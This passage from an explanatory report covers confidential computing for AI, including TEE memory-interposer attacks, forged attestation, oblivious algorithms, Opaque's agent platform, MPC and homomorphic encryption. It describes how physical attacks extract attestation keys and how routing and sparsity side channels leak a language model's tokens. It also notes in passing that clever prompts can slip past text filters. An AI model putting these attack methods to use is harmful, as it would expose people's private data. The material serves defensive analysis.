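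All four attacks require control of the server's system software and physical access, either to the machine or to its parts before delivery. WireTap and Battering RAM work only with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, passively observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek reported that the equipment for WireTap was bought second-hand. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven developed with the University of Birmingham, redirects memory addresses. Its board behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

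TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory current servers use. On Intel machines with every update installed and a fully trusted status, it extracted a key that certifies attestation keys. AMD's Zen 5 has a feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a TEE's memory. The interposer can still read that encrypted data from the wires, which let TEE.fail extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a TEE.

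De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, altered what DDR5 memory stored rather than only reading its traffic. Their board makes the memory module discard selected writes without alerting the processor, which later reads old data as if it were current. The board runs at full speed, so it is harder to notice than the TEE.fail equipment, which had to slow the memory down. On TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and it passed attestation. They also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory, and restored its original state. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that reading a victim's memory worked only in TDX's default mode. An optional mode with stronger integrity checks blocks that, but not the forged measurement.

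Intel and AMD declared the 2025 attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, citing its own 2021 paper on the limits of its memory encryption, though it recommended the optional integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. It kept to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail, and it gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its bulletin on a report from Battering RAM's developers and others. On Nvidia's developer forum, a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* accepts that a physical attacker could read the unencrypted links between GPUs in one multi-GPU mode, but adds that equipment to decode the proprietary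 signals may be hard to get. This is weak reassurance because interposers are getting cheaper.

In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* described a physical attack that might let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD had supplied fixes even though it placed the attack outside its threat model. Memory encryption is harder to fix because it is part of the circuitry. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no processor update can change it on existing chips.

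### What a stolen attestation key allows

An attacker who extracts the key to the hospital's disk exposes only the hospital's records, and the hospital can choose a new key. An attestation key is more dangerous because its holder can sign a report about any program on any machine. They could take an ordinary computer with no TEE, sign a report that it is running the hospital's approved program on up-to-date hardware, and ask the keyserver for the key to the records. The signature and the measurement would both pass, so the keyserver would release the key. The attacker could then do the same to other customers, including some who had never used the machine that the attestation key came from.

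Chuang and colleagues tried this on existing software. TDX and SGX attestations both depend on one Intel-signed program, so the key the researchers took from it worked for both. They could also present the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. Combining the two, they ran a language model application with no protection while it passed Nvidia's attestation. TEE.fail did not have to break the GPU itself, because the researchers could forge the report about the processor it depends on.

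Mior and DDRop also produce false reports, but by getting a genuine signer to sign them on a machine the attacker has tampered with. A copied key, by contrast, works anywhere until Intel discovers the theft and revokes the key.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research, published in 2026, that shows a further danger from compromised machines. An attestation identifies software but not its location, so an attacker can divert a connection. The customer then checks a legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection and that none prevented the diversion. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

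One remedy is for the hospital to accept only processors on a list it keeps, or to require proof that a machine is in a known data center. A key stolen from a processor in someone's garage is then useless, unless that processor is on the list. Some blockchain services started making such checks after TEE.fail.

### Trusting the data center

Chip makers respond to physical attacks by saying that servers belong in data centers, where the operator controls who gets near them. Intel tells customers to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. This is a good answer for a hospital worried about burglars or hackers abroad. Large cloud companies have guards, cameras and locked racks, and a hacker who has taken over a hypervisor from another country can't insert a circuit board. The Hacker News (2025) found no report of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

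Physical security is a poor answer for a hospital worried about the cloud company itself, because that company employs the guards. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, makes this objection in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). He grants that the attacks require physical access, but argues that these products are meant to keep data from whoever has the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, contractors, tampering during delivery, and government orders as possible routes to a server. Proof of location doesn't help with any of these, because it shows that the machine is in the operator's building, where a dishonest operator would have access to it.

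Still, the hardware makes spying more difficult for the operator. On an ordinary server, one administrator can copy patient records from a desk, perhaps from thousands of machines at once. With a patched TEE, spying requires both physical access to the machine and control of its hypervisor. A company can give these two kinds of access to different people and log every visit to the machines. This protects against a rogue employee, but the hospital has to take the company's word that the arrangement exists, and the company's management can override it.

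A hospital may worry more about the AI company whose model it uses than about the cloud company. If the AI company rents its servers, its staff can't normally reach the hardware, so an interposer attack would need help from inside the cloud company. Physical attacks then matter less, as long as the two companies don't cooperate. This separation doesn't exist when the AI company has its own data centers.

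The table assumes patched firmware and a sound program inside the TEE.

| Attacker | Protection that remains | What is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker who controls the hypervisor | Memory encryption, attestation and the locks on the building | Message sizes and timing, cache leaks from careless code, newly discovered firmware flaws, and customers who accept a report signed with a stolen key |
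| Rogue administrator | The same, plus separation of duties and records of visits to the machines | The same, plus the memory itself if the administrator can install an interposer or has an accomplice who can |
| Cloud operator | Patched firmware against software attacks; against physical ones, mainly contracts, audits, the law, and the risk that an employee talks | Data in use on any machine that the operator is willing to tamper with, and attestations forged with keys from its own processors |
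| State with physical access | Whatever legal limits apply in that country, and the hospital's choice of where its data goes | The same as for the operator, possibly under an order that forbids the operator to tell the hospital |

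## The Berkeley research on hiding data and access patterns

Most programs have no defense against leaks through the cache. Before founding Opaque, Popa and her Berkeley colleagues developed algorithms to defend against them. They concentrated on a program's access pattern, which is the sequence of memory or disk locations it accesses, and on the messages machines exchange when they share a job. Encryption hides what a record contains, but not when a program reads it or where the record goes next.

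### Leaks from encrypted data

In *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), Xu, Cui and Peinado showed how much an access pattern can reveal by attacking a prototype of Haven, a system designed to run ordinary Windows programs in SGX TEEs. The operating system manages memory in 4-kilobyte pages and can make any page temporarily unavailable. When the program next tries to use that page, the processor interrupts it and reports to the operating system which page was needed, but not its contents.

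The researchers ran FreeType, a common library for drawing text, on the whole of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* inside the TEE. FreeType runs different code for each letter, so the number of interruptions on a few chosen memory pages identified each character. The researchers reconstructed all 39,719 words from these counts alone, without a mistake, in each of ten runs. They also recovered 89 percent of the words exactly from a spell-checker, after using word statistics to choose between candidates.

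Messages between machines can be just as revealing. MapReduce, a method of dividing a large job among many machines, typically sends all records that share a value to the same machine for counting. Ohrimenko, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *Observing and Preventing Leakage in MapReduce*, analyzed this traffic for 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, assuming perfect encryption. Three jobs grouped people by age, birthplace and marital status respectively. An observer who knew the population's statistics could work out which machine handled which group, and then label every record with all three values. For example, the observer could find the record of the only divorced teenager in the sample who was born in Oceania.

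### Filtering and sorting eight rows

Suppose the hospital stores eight patient records in the cloud, encrypts each one separately, and asks for the patients who have cancer, who are in rows 3, 5 and 8. An ordinary filter running in a TEE reads the rows in order and copies each match to the output. Someone watching the memory sees eight reads, with a write after the third, fifth and eighth. An observer who knows the query can tell which rows belong to cancer patients, and one who also knows whose record the hospital uploaded fifth learns that this person has cancer.

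An oblivious algorithm has the same access pattern whatever the data contain. An oblivious filter reads every row and writes every row back with a flag added, 0 for cancer and 1 for anything else. It re-encrypts each row, so the eight new rows look equally random. The observer sees eight reads and eight writes whether or not anyone has cancer.

The program still has to separate the three rows from the other five, and picking them out directly would reveal where they were. It can instead sort the rows by flag and keep the first three. But with the usual sorting methods, each comparison depends on the results of earlier ones, so their access patterns also leak information.

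A bitonic sorting network, which Kenneth Batcher described in 1968, fixes all the comparisons in advance. For each comparison, the program reads two rows, puts them in order inside the processor, and writes both back, whether or not it swapped them. Eight rows take six rounds of four comparisons, 24 in all. The flags here start as 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0.

| Round | Pairs that put the smaller flag first | Pairs that put the larger flag first | Flags afterwards |
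|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 5–6 | 3–4, 7–8 | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 1–3, 2–4 | 5–7, 6–8 | 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3–4 | 5–6, 7–8 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 1–5, 2–6, 3–7, 4–8 | None | 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1–3, 2–4, 5–7, 6–8 | None | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | None | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |

The sixth round changes nothing in this case, but the program still has to run it, because stopping early would reveal something about the flags to the observer. The observer learns that the answer contains three rows but can't tell which of the original eight they were.

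For *n* rows, where *n* is a power of two, the network needs this many comparisons:

*n*/4 × log₂*n* × (log₂*n* + 1)

With eight rows, this is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. With about a million rows (2²⁰), it is 110 million. The ordinary filter reads each row once and doesn't sort.

The method also depends on every write producing new encrypted data. The original SGX hardware ensured this, but newer server chips do not. If a program relied on such a chip to encrypt its rows, someone with an interposer could tell whether the program had swapped a pair after each comparison by checking whether the encrypted data had changed. The program can prevent this by encrypting each row itself, which takes more time.

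### The 2017 system

*Opaque* (Zheng, Dave and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that uses these methods to query large databases. The paper's six authors included Zheng, Popa and Stoica, three of the company's five founders. The name stands for Oblivious Platform for Analytic Queries.

Opaque extended Spark SQL, a widely used program that runs database queries on many machines at once. Spark SQL's planner, Catalyst, turns a query into a series of steps. According to The Next Platform, a trade publication that quoted the paper at length, the researchers left Spark unchanged and added a few extensions to Catalyst. They also moved the planner from the cloud to the customer's side, because a malicious cloud that controlled the plan could make the job run incorrectly.

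Opaque had three modes, none of which hid the query itself. Encryption mode kept the data encrypted outside the TEEs and checked that the cloud had run the computation correctly. Oblivious mode also hid the access patterns of any step that involved a sensitive table, in memory, on disk and on the network. It still revealed the plan and the size of each step's input and output, such as the three rows in the hospital's answer. Oblivious pad mode hid those sizes by filling the final output with dummy rows up to a publicly known maximum.

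Opaque had to check the computation because the cloud still assigned work to the machines. Attestation could show that each TEE was running the right program, but a dishonest scheduler might leave out one machine's share of the records. A count of cancer patients that was a fifth too low would still look plausible. Opaque therefore gave each job an identifier and an encrypted graph of its steps, and gave each portion of the input its own identifier. If the final check on the customer's side succeeded, no attacker had affected the result.

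The researchers' conference slides explain aggregation with six patients, four with diabetes and two with cancer, and a query that counts patients by disease. An ordinary system sends all the rows for one disease to the same machine. Anyone who knows that diabetes is about twice as common as cancer can tell which group is which, and can then diagnose each new patient from where the row is sent.

Opaque first sorts the rows by disease with an oblivious sort. In the example, one machine then holds both cancer rows and one diabetes row, and a second machine holds the other three diabetes rows. Each machine scans its rows and produces a short summary. Opaque uses these summaries to work out that the second machine must start its diabetes count at one. Both machines then scan again and write one output row for every input row. The first machine writes a dummy row, "cancer: 2" and another dummy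 row, and the second writes two dummy rows and "diabetes: 4". A final oblivious sort moves the dummy rows to the end, where the program can discard them.

Opaque also had an oblivious join, which combines two tables, for example by matching patients with the drugs for their diseases. A join can use the same parts as aggregation when each patient row matches at most one row in the other table. The program puts both tables into one list and sorts it so that each disease's drug comes just before the patients who have that disease. It then scans the list, copies the drug's details into the patient rows that follow, and writes either a joined row or a dummy row for each row it reads.

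Oblivious sorts are slow, so Opaque's planner was designed to avoid them. Counting patients over 30 by disease would normally take three sorts: one to separate out the patients over 30, one to group them by disease, and one to remove the dummies. The planner merged the first two into one sort, by flag and then by disease.

Opaque's planner also took advantage of tables that aren't secret. To find the cheapest drug for each patient, an ordinary planner might start with the patient table because it is the smallest. Every later step would then involve patient data and have to be oblivious. Opaque's planner could first match the public lists of diseases and drugs without oblivious methods, then add the patient table last. Zheng and colleagues report that their planning techniques made queries two to five times faster.

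### What obliviousness cost

Zheng and colleagues compared Opaque with ordinary Spark SQL, which gives no such protection. Encryption mode ranged from 52 percent faster to 3.3 times slower. It was probably faster in some cases because much of Opaque was written in C++, while Spark runs on a Java virtual machine. Obliviousness had an overhead of 1.6 to 46 times.

Typical database work falls above the low end of that range. On a cluster of five SGX machines, the researchers ran a filter, an aggregation and a join from the Big Data Benchmark, a standard set of queries, on a million records. In encryption mode, these took between 0.47 and 2.3 times as long as on Spark SQL. With obliviousness, they took 21 to 45 times as long.

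Part of the slowdown came from the hardware. The SGX machines could hold only 128 megabytes in protected memory at a time, and had to encrypt data moving out of it and decrypt data moving in. Current server chips protect far more memory, so the 2017 figures probably overstate the slowdown for the same queries today, although an oblivious sort still requires the same number of comparisons.

Opaque was faster than earlier oblivious systems. In the researchers' test on a single machine, it ran PageRank, a method of ranking the points in a network by their links, 2,300 times faster than GraphSC, a system designed for oblivious graph calculations.

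### Training one model on several parties' data

The Berkeley group later combined Opaque with other tools in MC2, the project the company set out to commercialize. According to MC2's *A Platform for Secure Analytics and Machine Learning*, the project consisted of Opaque SQL for database queries and two systems for training models. One of these, Secure XGBoost, let several organizations train a single model on their combined data without revealing it to one another or to the cloud provider. Four of the company's five founders, all except Stoica, co-wrote the 2020 paper on Secure XGBoost.

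XGBoost is a popular program for training gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by applying a series of tests, such as whether a payment is larger than $9,000. Gradient boosting builds many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

Suppose two banks want to train a model together to detect money laundering. In the process described in *Secure collaborative training and inference for XGBoost* (Law, Leung and colleagues, 2020), the banks first agree on a sequence of commands and check the TEEs' attestation. Each bank encrypts its records with its own key, uploads them, and gives the key only to the attested TEEs. Each record carries its row number and the total number of rows, protected by an authentication tag, so the TEEs can detect whether the cloud has deleted or duplicated a record.

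Both banks must also sign each command before the TEEs will run it. An untrusted program in the cloud collects the signatures, and a counter in each command prevents the cloud from replaying an old one. Neither bank can secretly run a calculation that singles out the other's customers, although either can stop the project by refusing to sign.

Ordinary XGBoost leaks a lot through its access pattern, including the question chosen at each point in the tree and the complete ordering of the records. Secure XGBoost's oblivious version replaces every step whose access pattern depends on the data. It reads a table entry by scanning the whole table and keeping only the entry it needs. It hides a tree's shape by always building a full tree, one level at a time, and filling the unused places with dummy nodes. It sorts with a bitonic network.

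Law and colleagues tested the system on 100,000 synthetic records with 126 features each, using SGX machines in Microsoft's cloud. Without obliviousness, training took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long as in ordinary XGBoost. Adding obliviousness multiplied the training time by 16.7 to 178.2. Together, these figures imply that oblivious training took roughly 75 to 900 times as long as in ordinary XGBoost. The researchers advised users to choose their settings carefully, for example by dividing the data less finely and building more trees.

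The protection covers access patterns down to the level of a cache line, the small block in which a processor fetches memory. It does not cover timing, power consumption, or flaws like the one behind Foreshadow.

Ericsson used the system with network operators that didn't trust one another, to predict faults in cell towers. Scotiabank was leading a project with other Canadian banks to use it against money laundering, and Ant Financial was using it in production to assess credit risk. Law and colleagues don't report whether any of them used the oblivious version.

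### Language models

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is already oblivious. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so each token goes through the same matrix multiplications whatever the word is. An observer who sees which weights the program reads can count the tokens but learns little else. The exceptions are at the start of the process and in techniques that skip some of the arithmetic to save work.

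A language model first divides the prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a vocabulary. It then uses each token's number to fetch a row from a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Anyone who can see which row the program fetched can identify the token. *I Know What You Said* (2025) examines leaks through the processor's cache when a model runs on a local machine.

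Scanning the whole table, as Secure XGBoost does, would work here but would be slow. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4,096 two-byte numbers for each, the program would have to read about a gigabyte for every token it generated. Oblivious RAM reads less data by keeping the table in shuffled order and reshuffling it regularly, so that fetching the same row twice touches different places in memory. *OTRO* (2026) applies a version of it to the steps that turn text into tokens.

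Mixture-of-experts models present a harder problem because the text affects which weights the program reads. At many layers, a small component called a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from these choices alone. After training on 100 million tokens, it recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding noise to the choices reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) studies a related risk, that someone could use routing data to tell whether a particular text was in the private data used to fine-tune a model.

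Nuriyev and Kulp already had the expert choices, which a real attacker would have to obtain. *GATEBLEED* (2025) demonstrates one way to do so, using changes in the power state of the matrix unit in Intel server processors. The attack identified the chosen expert every time in a small prototype with two experts, one of which had at least eight more layers than the other. It became less accurate as the experts became more alike, and the experts in most large models are the same size.

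A GPU in confidential mode makes an attack harder because the host can't watch its protected memory. The risk is greater when a model is too large for one GPU and the operator places different experts on different GPUs. An attacker could then infer where the tokens went from the amount of traffic between the GPUs, and encrypting the connection alone would not prevent this. Nuriyev and Kulp list such distributed systems as one setting where expert choices might leak.

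The oblivious remedy would be to run every expert on every token and discard the results from experts the router didn't select. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in the H100 tests, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, so this would multiply the expert computation by sixteen and remove the main advantage of having experts.

Other shortcuts have the same weakness. Some serving systems save time by skipping calculations that would contribute almost nothing to the result, and which ones they skip depends on the text. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes an attack that extracts tokens from such systems. An operator can avoid this leak by turning the shortcut off, and can avoid the routing leak by using a dense model. Both choices slow inference, though perhaps by much less than the 21- to 45-fold slowdown in Opaque's database queries.

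### Whether the product kept the oblivious mode

There seems to be no public evidence that Opaque's commercial product ever included the oblivious mode. The group's free database software, also called Opaque, was published as an early preview without the mode or the check that the cloud had run the whole computation. The documentation for Opaque SQL, the later version in MC2, lists the mode as still missing and the check as work in progress.

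The company's launch announcement, published by AIwire as *Opaque Systems Unveils 1st Multi-Party Confidential AI and Analytics Platform* (2022), advertised protection against side-channel attacks. That could mean oblivious algorithms or a narrower defense. AMD later said that Opaque's AI platform relied on the memory encryption and attestation in AMD processors, neither of which hides access patterns.

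The company had practical reasons to drop the oblivious mode. Its researchers could make a database oblivious by rewriting a few operations, such as filters, sorts and joins, which every query then used. But a platform that runs customers' own models and AI agents doesn't have a short list of operations to rewrite.

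## The platform Opaque sold for AI agents and private training

ServiceNow wanted an AI agent that could explain to its salespeople how the company had calculated their commissions. The agent needed annual contract values and other private financial data, according to BigDATAwire's *Keeping Data Private and Secure with Agentic AI* (2025). Opaque ran the whole agent in TEEs and enforced rules about what the agent could access.

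### Building and running an agent

Customers built agents in Opaque Studio, which the company launched in October 2025. Studio used LangGraph, an open-source framework in which a developer lays out an agent as a graph of steps, such as searching a document store or calling a model, with connections that determine which step can follow. Developers could assemble the steps by drag and drop, according to the launch release, *OPAQUE Introduces OPAQUE Studio for Building Confidential AI Agents with Verifiable Guarantees* (MarTech Series). A customer that already had an agent could package it as a container, which bundles a program with the files it needs, and run it without Studio.

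The platform ran in the customer's own cloud account. Opaque's product page describes installing it on a Kubernetes cluster in which every machine is a TEE and any GPUs the customer needs run in confidential mode. Kubernetes is a system for running containers on many machines.

Before a run, the platform checked the attestations of the processors and GPUs and the measurements of the operating system and containers. A container that failed didn't start, and the platform released the keys to the customer's data only to containers that passed. The customer fixed each container's start-up settings in advance, and any later change made attestation fail.

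During the run, the platform enforced rules at three levels. A data rule might let only the commission agent read the table of contracts. A workflow rule limited the models, tools and outside addresses an agent could use, and a container rule limited what the program and its administrators could do. The container rules in a sample report from Opaque's June 2026 conference slides stop administrators from opening a command line in the container or reading its logs (Opaque, 2026). They also force all the container's network traffic through a proxy, which can require an attestation from the machine at the other end.

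After the run, the platform signed a record of what had run, when, and under which rules. The customer could export the record for an auditor.

The sample report comes from a machine in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's own attestation service verified it. A customer worried about Microsoft would have gained little from that check. Opaque's product page says that customers could also verify the evidence independently, with Opaque's developer kit or open-source tools.

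### From the document store to the answer

Suppose a salesperson asks an AI agent why last quarter's commission was lower than expected. The agent looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The table shows the question's path through the components in Opaque's slides.

| Step | What happens | In a TEE? |
|---|---|---|
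| 1 | Commission plans and contract values sit in a service such as Azure AI Search, Snowflake or Postgres | No |
| 2 | The question reaches the agent over an encrypted connection | Yes, on arrival |
| 3 | The agent checks its data rules and requests the relevant passages | The agent, yes; the search service, no |
| 4 | Filters check the prompt, and a sanitizer can remove personal details | Yes |
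| 5a | A model on the customer's confidential GPUs writes the answer | Yes |
| 5b | Or an outside service, such as Azure OpenAI or Anthropic, writes it | Not in Opaque's |
| 6 | The agent checks the answer, sends it and signs the record | Yes, until it leaves |

The third step is a weak point because a search service generally has to read text to match it to a question, so the operator of an outside service may be able to read both the text and the question. A related problem, according to the slides, is that the database holding the searchable copies often lacks the access rules of the systems the documents came from.

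Step 5b exposes more because the outside provider receives the figures behind a commission. A sanitizer can remove the salesperson's name, but a model needs those figures to explain the commission. ServiceNow ran its agent on H100 GPUs in confidential mode, which suggests that it used the first option.

The filters in step 4 came from Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails. According to Opaque's website, customers wrote rules for it in a language called Colang, for example to block a topic or restrict a tool. Opaque also said there that the model couldn't access sensitive data, which can't be true of the passages the model uses in its answer.

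### Opaque 3.0

Opaque announced version 3.0 on June 23, 2026. According to Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0, Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*, companies could apply it to their existing agents without rewriting them, in a public cloud, in a private cloud or on their own premises. Version 3.0 added two open-source projects, Agent Manifest for identifying agents and Confidential MCP for controlling their tool calls. Both drew on the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Imran Siddique had created at Microsoft before becoming Opaque's chief platform officer.

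The new version emphasized controlling actions more than filtering text. A clever prompt may get past a filter meant to block unacceptable sentences, but a rule that stops the agent from opening the payroll table applies however someone words the request. Aaron Fulkerson, the chief executive, had told Pulse 2.0 earlier in the year that even a well-behaved agent is a risk if it can reach everything. Limiting access does reduce that risk, but an agent that is allowed to read contracts and send email can still email a contract to the wrong person.

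Converge Digest's *OPAQUE Launches Open Framework for Verifiable AI Agents and Secure MCP* (2026) gave July 2026 as the date for general release. Customers would then have had the finished version for about three months before the sale to Anthropic.

### The purchase from Abu Dhabi

Opaque said on its website that the platform processed encrypted data without decrypting it. A TEE doesn't do this, because its processor works on decrypted data, but homomorphic encryption does. Opaque's purchase from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), announced on May 4, 2026, included technology for homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation.

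Opaque bought programs from TII, whose parent council had invested in Opaque in February. That month, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, described her side as both an investor and a partner. Opaque's (2026) purchase announcement doesn't include the price or the programs' names.

TII's own work suggests what they might be. Aaraj, Mateu and Sucasas (2025), in *Privacy and Security Foundations for training scalable decentralized AI*, describe three of the institute's tools. PetalGuard uses multi-party computation to help organizations train a model together, FANNG uses the same technique to run neural networks, and VEIL runs them under homomorphic encryption. According to the paper, secure enclaves, another name for the TEEs that are Opaque's main technology, have found some buyers but fall short on usefulness, privacy guarantees or both.

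### How three banks can add up their losses

Suppose three banks want to use multi-party computation to find their total fraud losses for the year without revealing their individual figures. Bank A lost $120 million, Bank B $250 million and Bank C $75 million.

Each bank splits its loss into three shares that add up to the loss modulo 1,000, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 1,000 counts. Bank A, whose loss is 120, picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, say 417 and 862. They add up to 1,279, which leaves 279. The third share must be 841, because 279 + 841 = 1,120, which leaves 120. Each bank keeps one of its shares and sends one to each of the other two banks.

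| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's loss | 417 | 862 | 841 | 120 |
| Shares of B's loss | 905 | 333 | 12 | 250 |
| Shares of C's loss | 268 | 590 | 217 | 75 |
| Column total modulo 1,000 | 590 | 785 | 70 | 445 |

Each bank then adds up the three shares it holds and announces the total. The announced numbers, 590, 785 and 70, add up to 1,445, which leaves 445. The banks have lost $445 million between them. (They have to know beforehand that the total is below 1,000, or they could mistake 1,445 for 445. Real systems use a far larger modulus.)

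Bank B has received the number 862 from Bank A. It would have been just as likely to receive 862 if A had lost nothing, so B learns nothing about A's loss from the share. But B can subtract its own loss from the total and learn that the other two banks lost $195 million together. If B and C tell each other their losses, they can work out A's loss exactly. No protocol can prevent this, because they only need to subtract their two losses from the correct total. With fifty banks, the other forty-nine would all have to combine their figures to work out one bank's loss this way.

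Collusion is more dangerous when the data owners leave the calculation to a few servers and send each one a share of every input, because servers that pool their shares can reconstruct all the inputs. Dahl (*Private Deep Learning with MPC*, 2017) trains small neural networks this way and assumes that the three parties won't collude.

A bank could also spoil the result by announcing a false column total. Protocols with active security protect against parties that break the rules in this way, and *FANNG-MPC* (Aaraj, Aly and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework designed to provide it. Active security can't stop a bank from entering a false figure for its own loss.

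Addition is easy because each bank can add its shares alone. Multiplication is harder because the product of two shared numbers includes terms such as A's share of one times B's share of the other, and no single bank holds both. The banks have to exchange messages to compute these terms, and a neural network has many layers of multiplications, each of which has to wait for the one before. TII's researchers consider FANNG and similar frameworks good for small models but not for models with billions of parameters.

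Training can avoid much of this overhead. In federated learning, each organization trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. The changes can still leak information. For example, an attacker might work out that a patient's record was used to train a model for some disease, and so learn something about the patient's health. But the server needs only the combined changes, so the organizations can add theirs up in shares, as the banks did with their losses. This probably explains why TII says PetalGuard works with models of any size, including large language models.

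### Computing on encrypted data

The banks' arithmetic can also illustrate computing on a ciphertext, the encrypted form of a number. Suppose a hospital wants a cloud company to add 120 and 250 without seeing them. It picks two secret random numbers, 611 and 804, and adds the first to 120 and the second to 250, again modulo 1,000. The cloud company receives 731 and 54, from which it can't learn anything about the original numbers, and returns their sum, 785. The hospital subtracts its secret numbers, which add up to 415 modulo 1,000, and gets 370.

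This toy method can only add, but fully homomorphic encryption can also multiply ciphertexts, and together these operations are enough to approximate a neural network. Recent systems for language models mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it with a slow operation called bootstrapping. Language models also use exponentials and division, which CKKS can't calculate directly, so programmers replace them with polynomials or repeated approximations.

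Three papers from 2026 give times for this kind of encrypted inference: *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues), *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues) and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues). BERT-Base is a small, older model that can classify text but doesn't write it.

| Study | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base processes one input | One H100 | 15.0 seconds |
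| You and colleagues | BERT-Base processes one input | Eight H100s | 4.94 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads a 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B writes one token | GPU | Under 100 seconds (estimate) |

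A 128-token prompt is about a paragraph long, and the times cover only reading it. At 100 seconds per token, writing a 200-token answer would take about five and a half hours.

The paper by You and colleagues doesn't give a time for the same work without encryption, but a rough estimate is possible. Llama-3-8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which an H100 can read from its memory in about 5 milliseconds, and processing a short prompt takes little longer than reading the weights once. The encrypted version is therefore probably around 10,000 times slower, in line with Chrapek and colleagues' upper figure.

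The methods are improving quickly. In 2025, a system called THOR reportedly ran BERT-Base in 602 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. You et al. cut this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU. Another improvement of that size would still leave encrypted language models hundreds of times slower than ordinary ones.

### Choosing between the three methods

| | TEE | Multi-party computation | Fully homomorphic encryption |
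|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the data owner trusts | The chip maker, the approved program, and whoever has physical access to the machine | Enough of the other parties not to collude | The mathematics, and the owner's own computer, which holds the key |
| Speed | Close to normal with well-tuned software | Fast for sums; slow for large networks, because the parties keep exchanging messages | Thousands of times slower for language models |
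| Suitable tasks | Large language models, agents, large databases | Joint statistics and training among organizations | Small classifiers and short calculations that can wait |

Homomorphic encryption would protect the hospital against the memory interposers that defeat TEEs, because the server never has the decryption key. It also prevents leaks through the server's access pattern, which can't depend on data the server can't read. But it doesn't by itself prove that the server ran the right model. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows its instructions, though it may try to learn private data, whereas attestation can identify the program that ran.

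In all three encrypted systems, the server holds the model's weights unencrypted. A developer that owns its servers can accept that, but one that rents them would expose its weights to the cloud company.

Only TEEs were practical for ServiceNow's commission agent. The purchase from TII made more sense for training, where a few banks or hospitals might wait days for a model that none of them could build alone. Opaque's announcement gives a hypothetical example of a national healthcare system training diagnostic models across jurisdictions. There seems to be no public record of a named customer using the TII technology on Opaque's platform.

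### Protection against quantum computers

The purchase also included post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most software still uses to agree on keys and sign documents. An attacker could record a hospital's encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later with such a machine, or use the machine to forge an old signature.

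Opaque's sample report from May 2026 lists keys for three standards from NIST, the US standards agency. ML-KEM sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA uses only hash functions. In June, Opaque and TII were still building the institute's cryptography into version 3.0.

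These keys protect the layers Opaque controlled, but the chip signs attestations with its own keys. AMD's SEV-SNP processors have used elliptic-curve keys for this, which a large quantum computer could break, and Opaque could not fix that in software.

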